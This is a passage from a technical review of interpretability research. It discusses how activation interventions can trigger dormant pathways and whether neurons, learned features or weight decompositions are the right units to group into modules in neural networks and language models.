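An experimenter who replaces the values of a group of units should therefore take all the new values from the same text. Those values will then be consistent with each other, though their combination with the values of the unchanged units may still be new to the model. Results vary with the text chosen, so this method requires more runs. McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 alternative prompts for each deletion. The new values can also favour a wrong answer, as they did in Han and colleagues' tests.

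*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that a wide range of intervention methods often produce activations outside the natural distribution. This can be harmless if the unusual part of the activation has no effect on behaviour, but it is a serious problem if that part activates a pathway the network does not normally use.

### Dormant pathways

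An intervention can activate a dormant pathway and so create a link that doesn't operate on any real input. Suppose two units p and q always have the same value, and a later unit computes p − q, so its output is always 0. Both units are 1 on text A and −1 on text B. If an experimenter runs the network on B but replaces p with its value from A, the output becomes 1 − (−1) = 2. Replacing both units leaves the output at 0. This is the reverse of the redundant pair, where replacing either unit alone had no effect but replacing both did.

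The output depends on p − q, which never varies, and not on p + q, which differs between the texts. Changing p alone changes both the difference and the sum, so p appears to carry information about the text to the output.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can happen when researchers replace activity along only one direction, a weighted combination of units. Researchers often look for the direction whose replacement changes the answer most, and this search can produce a combination like p. Makelov and colleagues found one in a task where the model must work out which of two people receives an object, in a feed-forward layer that earlier work had judged to contribute almost nothing. As *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) recounts, replacing activity along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while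 replacing the whole layer's activity increased it by 8%.

Makelov and colleagues consider another interpretation, in which the layer contains two signals that normally cancel, like p and −q. They find it implausible because nearly every feed-forward layer between two communicating components would then have to contain such a pair of signals. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that effects of this kind can still be meaningful. The small example partly supports both sides. Damaging p alone would change the output, but −q cancels p's effect on every text. Whether p belongs in the output unit's module depends on whether the module is meant to describe normal operation or to predict the results of damage.

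No simple check identifies a dormant pathway. Comparing the effect of replacing a direction with the effect of replacing its whole layer exposes the misleading direction, but *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that the direction Makelov and colleagues validated as genuine also had a larger effect than replacing everything at its site. Limiting the size of the change doesn't help either, because in the example, replacing p alone moves the activations by 2, less than the natural difference of 2.83 between the two texts.

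Makelov and colleagues supported their genuine direction with further experiments on its role in the model's computation, guided by an earlier manual analysis of the task. Such validation is feasible for a few directions, but would take a lot of work for the thousands of links in a graph of modules. Makelov and colleagues also argue that directions in the residual stream are less prone to the problem than directions inside feed-forward layers.

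## Neurons or learned features as the units to be grouped

Makelov and colleagues intervened on directions because a signal in a network may be spread across several units. The same issue arises in the search for modules, since the analyst has to decide what to group before partitioning the network. Derivatives help more with that decision than correlation does.

Suppose two activations x and y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the loss is L = F(x) + G(y), where F has second derivative p and G has second derivative q. The analyst can describe the same activity with axes turned by 45 degrees:

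u = (x + y)/√2, v = (x − y)/√2

The covariance of u and v is half the difference between the variances of x and y, which is zero. A correlation network therefore shows two unconnected nodes in either description. The loss Hessian, one of Lange and colleagues' similarity measures, does tell the descriptions apart. Its off-diagonal term is zero for x and y, because neither activation changes the other's effect, but for u and v it is

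∂²L/∂u∂v = (p − q)/2

With p = 3 and q = 1, the term is 1, half the size of the diagonal terms. An analyst can recover x and y by looking for the axes that make it zero. This fails if p = q, because the term is then zero for every choice of axes. In practice, p and q usually vary from input to input, so the average size of the term is zero only if they match on every input.

In many transformers, an analyst can rotate the residual stream and adjust the weights that read from it and write to it without changing any output. The rotation could still change a partition of the stream's entries, like the one Fernando and Guitchounts used. Neurons generally can't be rotated this way without changing the outputs, because each applies a non-linear function to its own input.

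### Directions chosen by their derivatives

Lucius Bushnaq, who co-wrote the posts about ducks and shadows, later worked on a method that picks directions by their effects. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) first find each layer's principal components, the uncorrelated directions along which its activity varies most. They drop directions along which activity hardly varies and rescale the others to have equal variance. As with x and y above, any rotation then leaves the covariance unchanged, so they can use derivatives to choose the directions.

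Bushnaq and colleagues then work backwards from the output. For each layer, they compute the Jacobian of the next layer's features on every input, stack the results into one tall matrix, and take its right singular vectors as the new directions. They drop directions with almost no effect on the next layer and scale the rest by the size of their effect. For a single input, this gives the sparsest possible interactions between the two layers, but they have no proof that it does so for a whole data set.

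The new directions become the nodes of a graph. The edge weights are integrated gradients between adjacent layers, squared before averaging so that opposite signs cannot cancel. The method deletes as many weak edges as possible without losing accuracy, then searches for modules with the Leiden algorithm, a successor of Louvain. Here, Leiden maximises Newman's Q on the logarithms of the edge weights.

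The rescaling step makes the result depend on the data's correlations again. In the duck-and-shadow network, the principal components are the total d + s and the difference d − s, and the Jacobian step leaves them unchanged. The graph then has two separate chains, one for the total and one for the difference, so both modules would mix ducks with shadows. A graph with one chain for ducks and one for shadows would be equally sparse, so sparsity doesn't favor either graph, and the 0.8 correlation in the pictures determines which one results.

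#### Results on small networks

The first tests used five small transformers trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Researchers already knew that such networks represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies, so a good partition should keep the frequencies apart. The modules mostly did this in one network, but Bushnaq and colleagues had picked that network as the simplest of the five and had halved the resolution parameter γ from its default of 1. The other four networks gave less clear modules, and the team concluded that its modularity algorithm was unreliable.

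The directions themselves gave mixed results against a baseline of plain principal components. They left out more of the activity that later layers do not use. In the middle layer, about 14 of the principal components across the five networks appeared irrelevant, compared with three of the new directions. The new directions were purer in only one network. In the other four, 61 of the 120 leading directions followed a single frequency almost entirely, compared with 63 principal components. The new directions needed fewer edges than the principal components across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the feed-forward layer in only three.

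The method worked better on small fully connected networks that classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 47 to 48% accuracy. The new basis needed fewer edges between every pair of layers in all five networks. In the network examined most closely, 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original, although the two hidden layers have 60 units each and so about 3,600 possible edges between them. One direction per layer carried nearly all the information about whether a picture showed an animal or a vehicle, while principal components spread that information over several directions.

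For each picture, the team set this direction to its average value for the correct category. Accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, so the direction clearly influences the answer. The result is weaker evidence that the direction does nothing else, because the category explained only 54% of its variance, and the benefit of giving the network the right category could outweigh the harm of erasing the remaining variation.

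#### Failure on language models

In GPT-2 small, a token's position in the text explained about 97% of the variance in the first four directions. Most of the other directions made little sense, and principal components were just as easy to interpret. In either basis, the team could remove 80 to 95% of the edges before the loss rose by 0.1. The new basis had only a slight, noisy advantage, though the advantage was more consistent in TinyStories-1M, a much smaller model. The remaining edges were still dense, and the team found no evidence of modules in either model.

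Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from the method's assumption that a layer has no more features than dimensions. A layer in a language model may have many more features than that, stored along overlapping directions, which is called superposition. In that case, no rotation of the axes could give each feature its own axis.

### Features that fire together

Sparse autoencoders take superposition into account. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, which fires when it is part of the sum. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped about 16,000 such features from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b by how often they fired together.

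They ran 50,000 documents through the model, divided the text into blocks of 256 tokens, and counted how often each pair of features fired in the same block. From these counts they computed the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation for yes-or-no data, and grouped the features by spectral clustering. When they used three clusters, which they call lobes, one was most active on code and mathematics, another on chat and other short text, and the third on scientific papers.

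Li and colleagues checked whether features in the same lobe also point in similar directions. They clustered the features again by direction alone and compared the two partitions, then trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction. Agreement between the partitions was 954 standard deviations above a comparison with shuffled labels, and the classifier's performance was 74 above a comparison with random directions. These figures rule out chance, but with so many features even a loose match would be enough to rule it out. They tried five measures of co-occurrence and reported these results for phi, which matched the directions best. The lobe for code and mathematics appeared with all five.

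The lobes were found without interventions, and the type of document is an obvious common input to their features. A page of code activates features for brackets and for indentation whether or not the model ever combines them. The features also cannot affect one another on a given text, since all of them describe the same layer. A lobe's boundary therefore separates features by the kind of text that activates them. The match between lobes and feature directions adds a little evidence about downstream effects, because later layers tend to respond similarly to features that point in similar directions.

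### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph can show how features in different layers influence each other. To build one, researchers replace the feed-forward layers with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. They then trace how much each feature contributes to later ones on a particular prompt. Anthropic researchers drew such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 and merged features with related roles into larger nodes by hand. This makes a graph easier to read, but grouping features by meaning may separate ones that interact strongly. Grouping them by their connections, as the Leiden algorithm does, would avoid this, though the modules would still be specific to one prompt.

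To find modules that hold for every prompt, an analyst could use the fixed weights that connect features through the residual stream. Superposition makes these weights unreliable because overlapping directions give many pairs of features a large weight by accident, as Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of the weights connected features that never fired together in millions of tokens. An analyst can use co-activation to discount links that exist in the weights but never operate on real text.

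The size of the dictionary can also affect which modules are found. A larger dictionary often splits a broad feature into narrower ones, for instance a feature for code into one for Python and one for C. The Python and C features rarely fire together, so clustering by co-occurrence could put them in different modules even though the model has not changed.

### Pieces of the weights

Transcoders approximate a network with simpler functions, so a module of their features may not correspond to any part of the network itself. Parameter decomposition instead divides the network's weights into pieces. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced this approach with a method that ranked the pieces by gradients and kept the top few for each input. According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the pieces must add up to the original weights, and the network should need as few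 of them as possible on any input.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a newer version to a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices:

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

Each term, called a subcomponent, reads activity along one direction, V_c, and writes along another, U_c. A separate network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token, from 0 to 1. During training, an adversary partly or wholly deletes the subcomponents estimated to be unimportant, in whatever combination does the most damage, and the model's output should stay the same.

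Requiring this for every combination catches errors that a single deletion would miss. If two subcomponents cancel each other, deleting both has no effect but deleting one does, so the method has to count both as important. The method handles backups less well. When c = max(a, b) and both inputs are 1, keeping a is enough to preserve c, whatever happens to b. Because the method is pushed to mark as few subcomponents as possible, it tends to mark only one of the two and may leave out the other.

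The decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents, an average of 205 of which mattered at each token. It is a rough account of the model. When only the important subcomponents were kept, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The output was fairly stable when the adversary had 20 steps to search for harmful combinations, but not when it had 160. However, when Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count. Transcoders used nearly all the features available to them, so their units depend much more on the size the analyst chooses.

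With these units, modules would divide individual neurons and attention heads. Every query and key subcomponent in the model's second attention layer had weight in more than one head. The two largest, which appear to help the model attend to recent tokens, were important at more than 96% of tokens and had substantial weight in several heads. Xu's groups of whole heads could not represent a function spread across heads in this way. However, Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that weight in several heads is only indirect evidence of shared computation.

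Their algorithm merges subcomponents into larger components when the network needs them on the same inputs, so the units are defined by deletion but grouped by co-occurrence. Common input could cause wrong merges here too, because almost every picture that requires the duck weights also requires the shadow weights. The team rarely used the merged components, since most subcomponents were interpretable on their own.

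Other researchers are trying to analyze weights and features together. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes each piece of the weights by what it reads, when it is active and what it writes. A module made of such pieces could include both the features and the operations that connect them.

### The renewed case for neurons

Researchers turned to learned features largely because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. In several 2026 studies, researchers argue that the field gave up on neurons too soon. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that feed-forward neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as sparse-autoencoder features do, and traced circuits directly through the neurons.

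In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire used preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B to estimate that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what qualifies as one job. Counting poles also changes the unit to be grouped from a whole neuron to one side of it. If a neuron's two sides do different jobs, they may belong to different modules, and a correlation computed from the whole activation would mix the two.

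Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), sorts a neuron's activations by the circuits they take part in, tracing both what drives the neuron and what uses its output. The study found that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have a single role or one that matters far more than the rest. A neuron with several roles would need to belong to several modules, which a partition does not allow. Deleting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert layers raised the loss by only 2.9%.

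Sparse neuron use may not make modules easier to find in larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token when its loss was allowed to rise by 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. An analyst would therefore have many more active units to group in the larger model.

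*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic in November, judges neurons by their output. It found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both on prompts about a password cracker called John the Ripper and on prompts about who wrote the Gospel of John. This neuron has two unrelated jobs if judged by what activates it, but only one if judged by its output. Upstream and downstream measures can therefore disagree about whether a neuron is a single unit, as well as about which units belong together.

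Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing in most layers, which should make it easier to compare neurons at different depths. But they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. So even if neurons can be interpreted individually, an intervention may have to change a group of them to have much effect.

Neurons could be the right units in some parts of the network and learned features in others. Linda Linsefors, who worked on the 2026 parameter decomposition, expects superposition in the residual stream but not among feed-forward neurons (*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, 2026). Linsefors points out that the decomposition found fewer subcomponents in the feed-forward layers than there are neurons. That count may be too low, because the subcomponents reproduce the model imperfectly and could be missing rarely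 used mechanisms. If Linsefors is right, a module that spans several layers would contain whole neurons from the feed-forward layers and learned directions from the residual stream.
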